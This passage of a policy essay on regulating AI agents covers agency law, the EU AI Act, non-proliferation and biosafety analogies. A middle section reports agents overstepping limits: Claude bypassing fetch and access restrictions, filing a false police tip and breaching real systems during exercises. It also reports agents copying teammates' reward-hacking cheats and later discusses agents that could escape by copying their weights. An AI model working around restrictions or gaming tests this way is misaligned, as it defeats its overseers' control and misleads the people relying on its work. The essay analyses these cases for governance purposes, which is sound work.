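Agents may also come to act more as if they had intentions. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites experiments in which agents persisted in their goals and developed their own strategies, and lists factors for deciding when a court should treat such conduct as intentional. Gervais and Nay would still not make the agent a legal person.

### An employee who does not care about money

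Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares deploying an AI agent to hiring someone. Both create what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which the principal delegates work to an agent who knows more about it and may have different goals. Employers deal with this by paying for good results, watching the work and punishing misconduct. Kolt finds all three methods weak when applied to AI agents.

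Bonuses and fines don't motivate a program that doesn't value money, and programming it to value money would create the conflict of interest that employers try to avoid. A person can't keep up with an agent that takes thousands of steps an hour. A second AI agent could monitor the first, but it may have the same faults. The owner can switch an agent off, unless the agent can resist or the owner would lose too much by stopping it.

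Kolt adds that the trouble is often an agent's lack of competence, which rewards and punishments do little to improve. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that the staff wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. Anthropic improved the system, and it did much better in the company's own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, however, it gave away a PlayStation and lost more than $1,000.

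Kolt therefore directs the rules at people and takes some of them from the common law of agency. A human agent may normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent, or in an emergency when the principal is unreachable. The same default would suit AI agents that start other agents. He also favours identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved in a transaction, and logs of what it did. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, would go further and use agency law in training the agents themselves.

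Under agency law, though, a principal's liability often depends on how much control she had, so a deployer could reduce her liability by supervising her agent less. Kolt avoids this problem by asking which party was best able to prevent the harm and which has the resources to repair it. For the misdirected e-mail, that would usually be the company that built the agent, since the physiotherapist could not inspect or change its design.

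### Resilience and non-proliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to policies meant to keep powerful AI in few hands. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls these policies non-proliferation, a term from nuclear arms control. They include licences to build models and bans on releasing them openly. The essay argues that such policies would fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. It also argues that they would make society more fragile. If everyone relied on two or three licensed models, one flaw could affect every product built on them, much as Windows worms spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran the same system.

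Opponents of arms control for AI agents prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit damage whatever its source. A model that writes a persuasive e-mail can't detect whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so the better defences are spam filters, safer browsers and trained staff. The NotPetya attack partly supports this. Microsoft had issued a patch for the Windows flaw more than three months before the attack, and firms that had installed it everywhere closed off one of the ways the code spread. However, the code could still use stolen passwords to spread to patched machines.

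For accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor think the right comparison is nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons, because the harm falls mostly on the careless country, which therefore has a reason to regulate. They would leave the rules to each industry's regulators, and point to self-driving cars, where Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. The comparison with nuclear power is only partly reassuring, because fallout from Chernobyl also reached other countries.

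Narayanan and Kapoor reason from the slow spread of AI, but *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, it does not follow that people can control it as they controlled earlier tools. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect an agent to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, but OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a safety test, before anyone had trusted them with either kind of task.

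*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, concedes that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, that hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that governments have done little about it. It still argues that non-proliferation would delay the spread of AI capabilities by a few months at most. Nuclear controls were partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and AI has no such bottleneck.

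This argument applies directly to limits on computing power and to bills that forbid capabilities. It is weaker against the general purpose criterion, which isn't a non-proliferation rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any water company buy chlorine, and a treaty on the same pattern would let anyone with a peaceful use for an agent have one. Supporters of such a treaty would still need a way to verify compliance without a bottleneck to monitor.

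### Europe's purpose test

The European Union has already written a purpose test for AI. Its AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, came into force in August 2024 and sorts most systems by "intended purpose". This is the use that the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, has in mind, as its instructions, advertising and technical documents show. The Act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. It then classes a system as high-risk in two cases:

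- the system is a product, or a safety component of one, that existing EU safety law covers, such as a lift or a medical device;
- the provider intends it for one of the eight areas in the Act's Annex III, which include education, employment and the courts.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test for accuracy and robustness, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Providers of most other systems have few obligations.

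The physiotherapist's scheduling agent would probably not be high-risk, but the same software would be if a hospital used it to decide which emergency patients to see first, because Annex III lists emergency triage.

The CWC lists permitted purposes, whereas the AI Act lists risky ones and leaves nearly everything else alone. A dangerous use that nobody thought of therefore stays lightly regulated until legislators add it to Annex III. The CWC's drafters saw the same weakness in a list of poisons.

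General-purpose AI made the problem worse. A lift controller is built for a specific purpose, but the model behind a chatbot can write poems, plan holidays or search a network for security holes. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the member states' governments added one during the negotiations, and the Act now regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability.

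The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models requires the makers of the most capable models to test them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A test based on purpose was supposed to make this kind of threshold unnecessary. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 names four risks that companies must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta has refused.

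A purpose test may still work for AI. The CWC's test applies to whoever holds a chemical, at any time, while the AI Act's test depends mainly on what the seller intended when it put the system on the market. A test that applied to each deployer would suit general assistants better, but officials would have to check millions of deployers.

The EU has moved partly in that direction. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, described by Gardhouse and colleagues, would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. Like the BWC's "no justification" test, the classification would not depend on the provider's word.

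A company that adapts someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. For example, a hospital that made a triage tool out of a scheduling agent would become the tool's provider. After the 2026 amendments, the original provider must help that company by supplying documents, disclosing known faults and giving access for testing, unless the original provider had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system in that way.

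Classification remains hard even so. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%. They also find that the EU AI Act fits agents badly in other ways. Providers must design for human oversight, but the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. Much of the danger depends on the tools an agent uses, but the firms that make those tools largely fall outside the Act. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the models, had about 125 staff for all its work in late 2025.

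The amendments also postponed the main test. The table shows the dates now in force.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's powers to enforce those duties, and most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the areas in Annex III |
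| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under EU safety law |

The Annex III rules of the EU AI Act were due to apply from August 2026 but were delayed, partly because the technical standards were late. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, puts the delay at sixteen months. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels has only bought time. No provider has yet had to comply with the part of the Act that uses a purpose test, so Europe has no compliance experience to show how such a test handles agents.

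### Where ordinary law falls short

A court awards damages only after the harm is done, when the employer has already read the e-mail. Supporters of ordinary law reply that the prospect of paying damages affects how companies design agents, and that safety rules such as the AI Act's apply before a sale. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third safeguard, designing agents to obey the law themselves, so that they would refuse an illegal order as a decent employee would.

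These replies work for most harms but not for the irreversible loss of control that Bengio and colleagues fear, because no compensation could undo it. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether its probability is above zero. Readers who agree will find ordinary law sufficient for civilian agents, but those who put the probability at even 1% probably won't.

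Bankruptcy is a more common problem. Suppose a start-up with €100,000 in assets deploys an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing €100 million of damage. The expected harm is €100,000, but the start-up can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is €100. It has little financial reason to spend more than that on precautions.

Kolt's test would help by moving liability to parties that can pay, usually the large companies that supply the models. Governments could also require insurance, as they do for cars. But insurers may refuse to cover the worst losses. After the NotPetya cyberattack, Merck sought about $1.4 billion from its insurers, and several argued that the attack was a Russian military operation and so fell under their exclusion for acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled. By then Lloyd's of London had told its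 members to exclude the most severe state-backed attacks from their cyber policies.

Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that the law has given legal status to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but always with human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. An AI agent may act with no such person behind it, so there may be nobody to sue. She concludes that making agents legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the real question is enforcement.

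Enforcement is hardest across borders. The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and foreign systems whose output people use there. Authorities can fine a company, order it to withdraw a system, and in some circumstances ask online services to cut off access. These powers work on a firm like OpenAI, which wants European customers, but have almost no effect on an anonymous operator in a country that won't cooperate.

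States could cooperate on AI agents without treating them as weapons. The Chicago Convention of 1944, for example, set common rules for civil aircraft and excluded military ones. An arms control treaty might be no easier to reach than a civil agreement, since Perry World House finds that states have managed at best informal cooperation on information technologies such as the internet.

Military agents are the hardest case for this position. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay. In the United States, contractors who build equipment to the government's specifications have a defence against many product liability claims. A military agent that attacks an enemy's power grid would therefore fall outside nearly all the law described in this section.

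The exemption also depends on purpose, but with the opposite effect. A military purpose takes an AI system out of the Act, whereas under the CWC a military purpose that relies on a chemical's toxicity makes the chemical illegal. Governments could stretch the Act's exemption in the same way as the CWC's law enforcement exemption.

Supporters of keeping AI agents outside arms control can answer that armed forces must still obey the law of war, and that Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons. But each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and few are known to do it systematically. Someone can consistently support a treaty on military agents while wanting ordinary law to govern civilian ones.

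## How far the behaviour of deployed AI agents can be bounded

Whether ordinary law is enough for civilian agents depends partly on how well people can control them. The case for banning possession of some agents depends on this even more, because its first premise is that the people who release them cannot limit what they will do. In 2026, AI companies described how their own agents had exceeded their limits, and researchers ran large experiments on why agents do this.

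Deployers limit agents through written instructions, such as "do not submit any forms", and through the software around the agent, such as a browser that cannot submit forms. Instructions work only if the agent follows them, while software limits work whatever the agent does, unless the software has a fault.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. Claude:

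- ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
- worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token;
- used link-shortening services to get round limits in the tool with which it fetches web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic told the agencies and the White House, and described the real-world impact as minimal. The last two items involve enforced limits, so an enforced limit with a gap may also fail.

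The only case with many public details happened in Philadelphia. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a site that collects tips about unsolved murders and submitted a form saying it might have information about one of them. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

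It is hard to say which limit Claude broke here. An agent that invents its own tasks on random pages will sooner or later find a form that it should leave alone, and nobody could have predicted which one. The delay is more worrying than the choice of form, because a more plausible tip might have sent detectives after the wrong person weeks before anyone could correct it.

Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot finish a task as given. According to a summary of the report on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026), Anthropic thought that stating the permitted targets and actions more clearly might have prevented some of the failures. Anthropic also accepted that people give agents vague tasks every day. While it checks its security and monitoring, it has stopped relying on instructions alone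 and has cut live web access for internal evaluations, as *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports.

A collection of cases does not give a failure rate, though an earlier disclosure came closer to providing one. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but the exercises were connected to the internet by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner.

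Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, from exercises in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The search missed another set of transcripts from runs with internet access, where Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Most of those transcripts came from runs with no opportunity to do this kind of damage, so dividing four incidents by 481 million would understate the risk.

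These incidents support the premise in one respect, because Anthropic's testing before release had not shown that its models would behave this way. In a later simulation of one incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. But the models were asked to hack in these exercises and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products, so the figures are weak evidence about an agent that books appointments. Anthropic also believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. If so, the failure was one of engineering, which is easier to correct than a model's inclinations.

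### How cheating spreads between agents

The incidents involved single agents, but companies increasingly run agents in groups that read one another's work, where a written limit can fail because of what other agents have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the tests and told agents to stop and explain why if they could not finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, usually by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

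Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, registering each experiment's design and predictions beforehand. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier code. When the record contained a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheating did not always prevent more of it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record cheated anyway. The record included the rejected code, which showed them how to pass the test.

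Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

This looks much like an infection, but the habit was easier to get rid of. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%, only slightly above the 32%. Warnings also helped. When honest agents in the networks posted a warning about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds instead of 30%. In smaller teams, however, 82% still cheated if the warning came after the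 cheat had been labelled as accepted in the record.

Most of the headline figures come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which more than 16,000 of the agents used. The cheating rate of another OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, rose from 17% to 58% after one accepted cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. So the weakness is common but not inherent in agents. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the results do not predict how often such a chain of cheating would start in an ordinary company.

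### Teams that miss what one agent would catch

A group of agents can also do harm without breaking any instruction. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers that all used the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

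The test data had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. A program that treated 27 of the patients with sepsis and discharged everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, which was over budget. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 people. The agents therefore had to choose between saving lives and keeping to the budget, and the study measured which they chose.

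With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program, or about 16 more missed patients in a test set with 28 cases. The gap was about 35 points for two slightly older models and five points or less for the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer who tested one agent, or tested a team on one task, could not have predicted these results.

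Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for what happens when bystanders each assume that someone else will help. Each programmer wrote its own part, and teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, or fix it. These differences accounted statistically for 84% of the sepsis gap but explained the news results much less clearly.

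Giving the agents a group chat or having them review one another's code did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work, and one programmer became safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this combination brought teams back to the single agent's level with every model.

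A designated safety lead is a written limit, so written limits are worth having, and they seem to work better when one agent is responsible for them. But the study covers only Claude models, with two pairs of goals that cannot both be met and a smaller test on consulting proposals. The standard of comparison is what one agent would have chosen, and a hospital might disagree with that choice too.

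### How long agents work without a person

A small failure rate matters more as agents take on longer jobs, because an agent that takes more steps before anyone checks its work has more chances to go wrong. Suppose that an agent exceeds its limits once in 10,000 steps on average and that the steps are independent. The chance that it does so at least once is about 1% over 100 steps and about 39% over 5,000 steps.

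METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of this growth. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that rate it grows roughly tenfold in a year, so if the trend continued it would reach 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027.

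The hours in METR's estimates are the time human testers took to complete the tasks, not the time an agent can run alone, and a model may finish the same task much faster (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The longest estimates are also rough. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in March that one model's estimate of about 12 hours had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

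The measure is least helpful on reliability. A regulator would want to know how long an agent can work with at least a 99% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring this would take many more tasks, all very short, and that METR's tasks are "cleaner" than real work. The horizon also does not distinguish between an agent that fails by writing bad code and one that fails by getting round a restriction.

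Anthropic's September assessment gives more direct evidence of unattended work. Each run in the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, with no human messages during that time. A person who checked once a day could have missed most of a run.

### What security agencies advise

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States treat agents as risky but manageable in their joint guidance, which dig.watch summarises in *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. They advise organisations to use agents mainly for low-risk tasks, introduce them gradually, require a person's approval for high-impact actions and avoid giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. The guidance also mentions deceptive behaviour and chains of decisions that nobody can follow, which the agencies want organisations to deal with as part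 of ordinary cybersecurity.

That is expert judgement, not measurement, and it concerns organisations that want to control their agents. GCSP, which also looked at armed forces, found in April 2026 that many uses of agents were still experimental and that the agents were "rather limited in their effectiveness", an assessment that has dated quickly. Its finding that people still set an agent's broad goals, so that using an agent is a form of delegation, has held up better. GCSP expected the new risks to be most serious in military use, where the stakes are high and states are racing to adopt the technology. Lopez Conte (2026), in *Agentic AI and International Security*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, also covers both the risks to peace and ways to strengthen safeguards.

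### What stops an agent and what stops a virus

In 1977 an influenza strain that closely matched viruses from the 1950s appeared in China and the Soviet Union. Many scientists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Nobody could contain it, and it infected people every year until another strain displaced it in 2009.

Most commercial agents use a model that runs on a company's servers, and they have to send those servers a new request for each step. If the company refuses the next request, the agent stops. An agent does not depend on a company in this way if its owner downloads the model and runs it on her own machine.

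| Control | Agent on a company's servers | Agent on its owner's machine | Escaped virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording what it does | The company can log every step | Only the owner can | Doctors infer it from cases |
| Slowing it down | The company can cap requests | Websites can cap requests they receive | Isolation and distancing |
| Withdrawing access | The company, or whoever issued a key | Whoever issued a key | Vaccination, if a vaccine exists |
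| Stopping it | The company can refuse requests | The owner, or police who find the machine | Rarely possible once it is widespread |

Each control in the second column works only if the company cooperates and pays attention. Anthropic had complete logs of its January incident but did not discover the incident until August. Companies can use software to monitor the logs, but it also misses some cases. Switching an agent off cannot undo what it has already done.

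The third column exists because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Vaid's study included two such models, and both also copied their teammates' cheats. One of them, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, has about eight billion weights, which at two bytes each take up 16 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. Vaid ran it on a single graphics card, and Meta had no part in the experiment and could not have stopped it.

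Publishing a model's weights, like releasing a virus, cannot be undone. Meta can release a better version of the model, but it cannot delete the copies people have downloaded. It also cannot guarantee that those copies still behave as it intended, because anyone with the weights can train the model further and remove its safeguards.

Unlike a virus, a model's weights do nothing until someone runs them, which takes hardware and electricity. The most capable models need far more than one graphics card, which limits who can run them and gives investigators a data centre to look for. A model on a memory stick is closer to a sealed vial than to an outbreak. The comparison with an outbreak would fit better if an agent could break into other computers and install working copies of its own model there. An agent that depends on a company's servers can leave programs and messages behind, but it cannot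 take its model elsewhere unless it steals the weights.

### Which agents resemble an uncontainable weapon

The physiotherapist's agent does not resemble one, because although it may write to the wrong patient, she can cancel its access to her e-mail and the company behind it can stop it. Most office agents can be stopped in the same way, and Anthropic could still switch off the agents in its reports when it noticed what they were doing. The behaviour of these agents is not bounded in the strict sense, but people could limit how far it went.

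The closest match is a capable hacking agent that uses published or stolen weights, runs on machines whose owner does not want to stop it, and can install itself elsewhere. Some military agents also come fairly close. An army might design an agent to work inside an enemy network without contacting its operators, since a connection could reveal it. Its users would then be unable to stop it even if they wanted to, much like a drifting mine.

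The first premise of the case for a ban is therefore true of only a minority of agents. Whether it is true of a particular agent depends mainly on where the model runs, what the agent can reach and who can cut it off, none of which a test of the model alone would reveal. This can also change suddenly. A developer can fairly easily withdraw a model that only it can run, but once the developer or a thief publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw it. Any rule meant to prevent an uncontainable agent would have to apply before the weights are published.

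## Whether a test of purpose can reach harm that nobody intended

The general purpose criterion forbids people to hold dangerous things for prohibited purposes. A developer whose agent escapes may have had a good reason for building it and may not have intended the escape. The best-known accident in the history of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) helps to show what the criterion covers in such a case.

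### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city. Independent scientists could not investigate there until 1992, and by then the KGB had confiscated the hospital records.

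In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) identified 66 people who had died and 11 who had survived. Their sources were a list that the Russian government had used to compensate families, gravestones, notes on 42 autopsies and interviews with relatives. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of these 77 patients, so they could map where each had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. The map put 60 of them in a strip about 4 km long that ran south from the compound. Livestock had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 km away.

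Weather records date the escape to 2 April, when the wind blew along the strip for most of the day. It hardly ever did so again that month. Five victims who lived and worked elsewhere in the city had attended army reserve classes next to the compound that week, starting on 2 April. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped.

None of this showed what the compound was for. Officials there said they had been developing a better vaccine, and Meselson and colleagues wrote that the nature of the work "remains to be learned". According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a later survey of such accidents, workers were processing anthrax for use in missiles, and the spores escaped because of a misunderstanding about a filter removed for cleaning. Russia admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had continued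 an offensive programme after the BWC took effect.

The escape of anthrax did not itself break the treaty, although the programme did. If Compound 19 had been a vaccine plant, holding no more anthrax than its work required, the same missing filter and the same wind would have killed the same people without any breach of the BWC. A similar escape happened in the Chinese city of Lanzhou in 2019, when a factory making an animal vaccine against brucellosis, a feverish disease that people usually catch from livestock, treated its exhaust with out-of-date disinfectant. More than 10,000 people later tested positive. The Chinese authorities withdrew the factory's licences for the vaccine, and the company apologised and offered compensation. The leak was a serious failure, but it was not a matter for an arms control treaty.

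### The rules for accidental releases

Laboratories try to prevent such escapes with four biosafety levels, each of which adds working practices, equipment and building features to the one below. At level 1, staff may work on an open bench. At level 4, they wear suits with their own air supply or handle the germs inside sealed cabinets. According to the trade magazine Lab Manager, levels are assigned to the work rather than the organism, so the same germ may need different levels depending on what staff do with it and on its volume and concentration.

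The American manual that describes the levels, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is advisory, and its central principle is that laboratories should assess the risk of each procedure. WHO (2021) went further when it revised its own manual and dropped the usual pairing of each group of pathogens with a fixed level. It gave the example of COVID-19, where people can use a rapid test outside any laboratory but growing the virus calls for heightened precautions.

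National and regional laws turn part of this into a duty. Under the European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009), anyone who plans to work with genetically modified microbes in containment must assess the work and place it in one of four risk classes. If the right class is in doubt, the stricter precautions apply unless the authority accepts evidence for lighter ones. Work in the top two classes cannot start without the authority's written consent, which may take 45 days, or 90 at premises that are new to such work. The directive defines an accident as a significant and unintended release that could endanger people or the environment. The user must report an accident immediately, with the identity and quantity of the microbes, and the government must then alert any other member state that the accident could affect.

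The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted in 2000, deals with releases that cross borders. It covers living modified organisms, so it would not have applied to an ordinary strain of anthrax. Its parties must take measures to prevent unintentional crossings. If a release may cross a border and do significant harm, the state where it happened must notify the states at risk as soon as it knows of the release, giving the estimated quantity, the date, the possible effects and a contact. This duty is fuller than the one navies had to warn of mines they could no longer watch, and it would work just as well for an escaped AI agent.

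The protocol also asks states to try to ensure that an organism is observed before use for a period that suits its life cycle or generation time. For software, that period could be short. An agent that copied itself every ten minutes would go through 144 generations in a day, whereas a forester testing a modified tree might wait decades for one. But a capable agent, unlike a tree, may recognise that someone is watching it, a difficulty that Cohen and colleagues raised about testing in general.

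None of these rules depends on anyone's motive. A careless vaccine maker and a careless weapons maker would owe the same report.

### Safety levels borrowed from laboratories

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) defined AI safety levels "modeled loosely after" the American biosafety levels. A model that could play only chess would be at level 1, and Anthropic put its chatbot at the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without help. Each higher level required tighter security and more testing.

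The policy distinguished deployment risks, which come from people using a model, from containment risks, such as theft or escape during internal use, which come from "merely possessing" the model. Anthropic wrote that autonomous systems could become a source of catastrophe "even if no one deliberately intends to misuse them". So the laboratory model dealt with accidents from the beginning, which is its main advantage over a test of purpose.

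Anthropic pointed out at the time that the comparison was weak because the highest biosafety levels are for pathogens that exist, while the higher AI levels were for systems that nobody had built. Lists of precautions for such systems were bound to be guesswork, and Anthropic has since retreated from them. In October 2024 it turned the self-copying threshold into a "checkpoint" that triggers more tests rather than automatically requiring stricter safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July calls fixed lists of controls for future levels "overly rigid" and recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe enough.

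WHO had made much the same change for laboratories, but a laboratory in the EU has to satisfy an inspector. Anthropic largely judges its own arguments, although outside reviewers now examine some of its risk reports and it says that third parties should ideally govern all the leading developers. These arguments are also getting harder to judge. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out one of its thresholds, for AI that automates AI research, required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

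The approach has still spread. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, and traces parts of the Californian, New York and European rules on advanced AI to these frameworks.

Containment suits agents that a company is still building or testing. Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, in which agents reached real systems from exercises that were supposed to be sealed, resemble laboratory leaks. Containment suits an agent on sale less well, because that agent is useful only if it can act on the outside world. It is more like a modified crop that a company wants to plant in a field. The Cartagena Protocol requires advance notice to the importing state for organisms meant for release there. The state has up to 270 days to decide, and its silence does not count as consent. At the rate METR reported in November 2026,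 a doubling about every 3.6 months, the length of task that AI models can complete would grow more than fivefold in 270 days.

### What a lack of justification can show

Supporters of the chemical and biological model can fairly reply to the Sverdlovsk example that the BWC tests whether a stock is justified, not what its owner intended.

American law shows how far this can go without any proof of a hostile motive. It attaches three different consequences to biological agents:

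- **Seizure.** Under the U.S. Congress' *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* (1990), the Attorney General may ask for a warrant to seize an agent that has "no apparent justification" for a peaceful purpose. This is a separate ground from the agent's connection with a crime.
- **Up to ten years in prison.** This is the maximum for the 2001 offence of holding an agent without a reasonable justification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons*.
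- **Up to life in prison.** Title 18 of the U.S. Code reserves this for people who possess an agent for use as a weapon, or who help, threaten or conspire to do so.

A law on AI agents could use the same steps. A regulator could order a company to shut down an agent whose powers went far beyond its job, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. People who knowingly kept such an agent would face heavier penalties, and those who meant to attack with it would face the heaviest. That would avoid the problem in the *Bond* case, where prosecutors had only a weapons charge to apply to a private quarrel.

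How much accidental harm this would prevent depends on where the harm comes from. When the physiotherapist's agent misread "Thursday", it used only the calendar and e-mail access that the job required. An inspector would have found nothing to object to, and the patients would still have had the wrong date. But the agent could message the patient's employer because it had permission to write to anyone, when the job required writing only to patients at the addresses they had given the physiotherapist. The extra permission had no justification, although few small businesses would have thought to remove it.

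The result therefore depends on how specifically the law describes a permission. "Access to e-mail" is easy to justify for a scheduling agent, but "access to e-mail, including any address it can find" is not. Anthropic's four incidents are an easier case because the internet connection was a mistake that nothing justified. An auditor who compared the written set-up with the real one could have found it before any agent started work.

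### Four agents under the draft article

The illustrative Article I for AI agents would ban any agent whose autonomy, access, scale or running time is not justified by a stated peaceful purpose. The four deployments below are invented to test that wording.

| Agent | Stated purpose | Permissions | Copies | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Check a furniture maker's bills against its orders and pay them | Read the accounts inbox and order records; pay known suppliers up to €5,000 a bill | 1 | Two hours a night |
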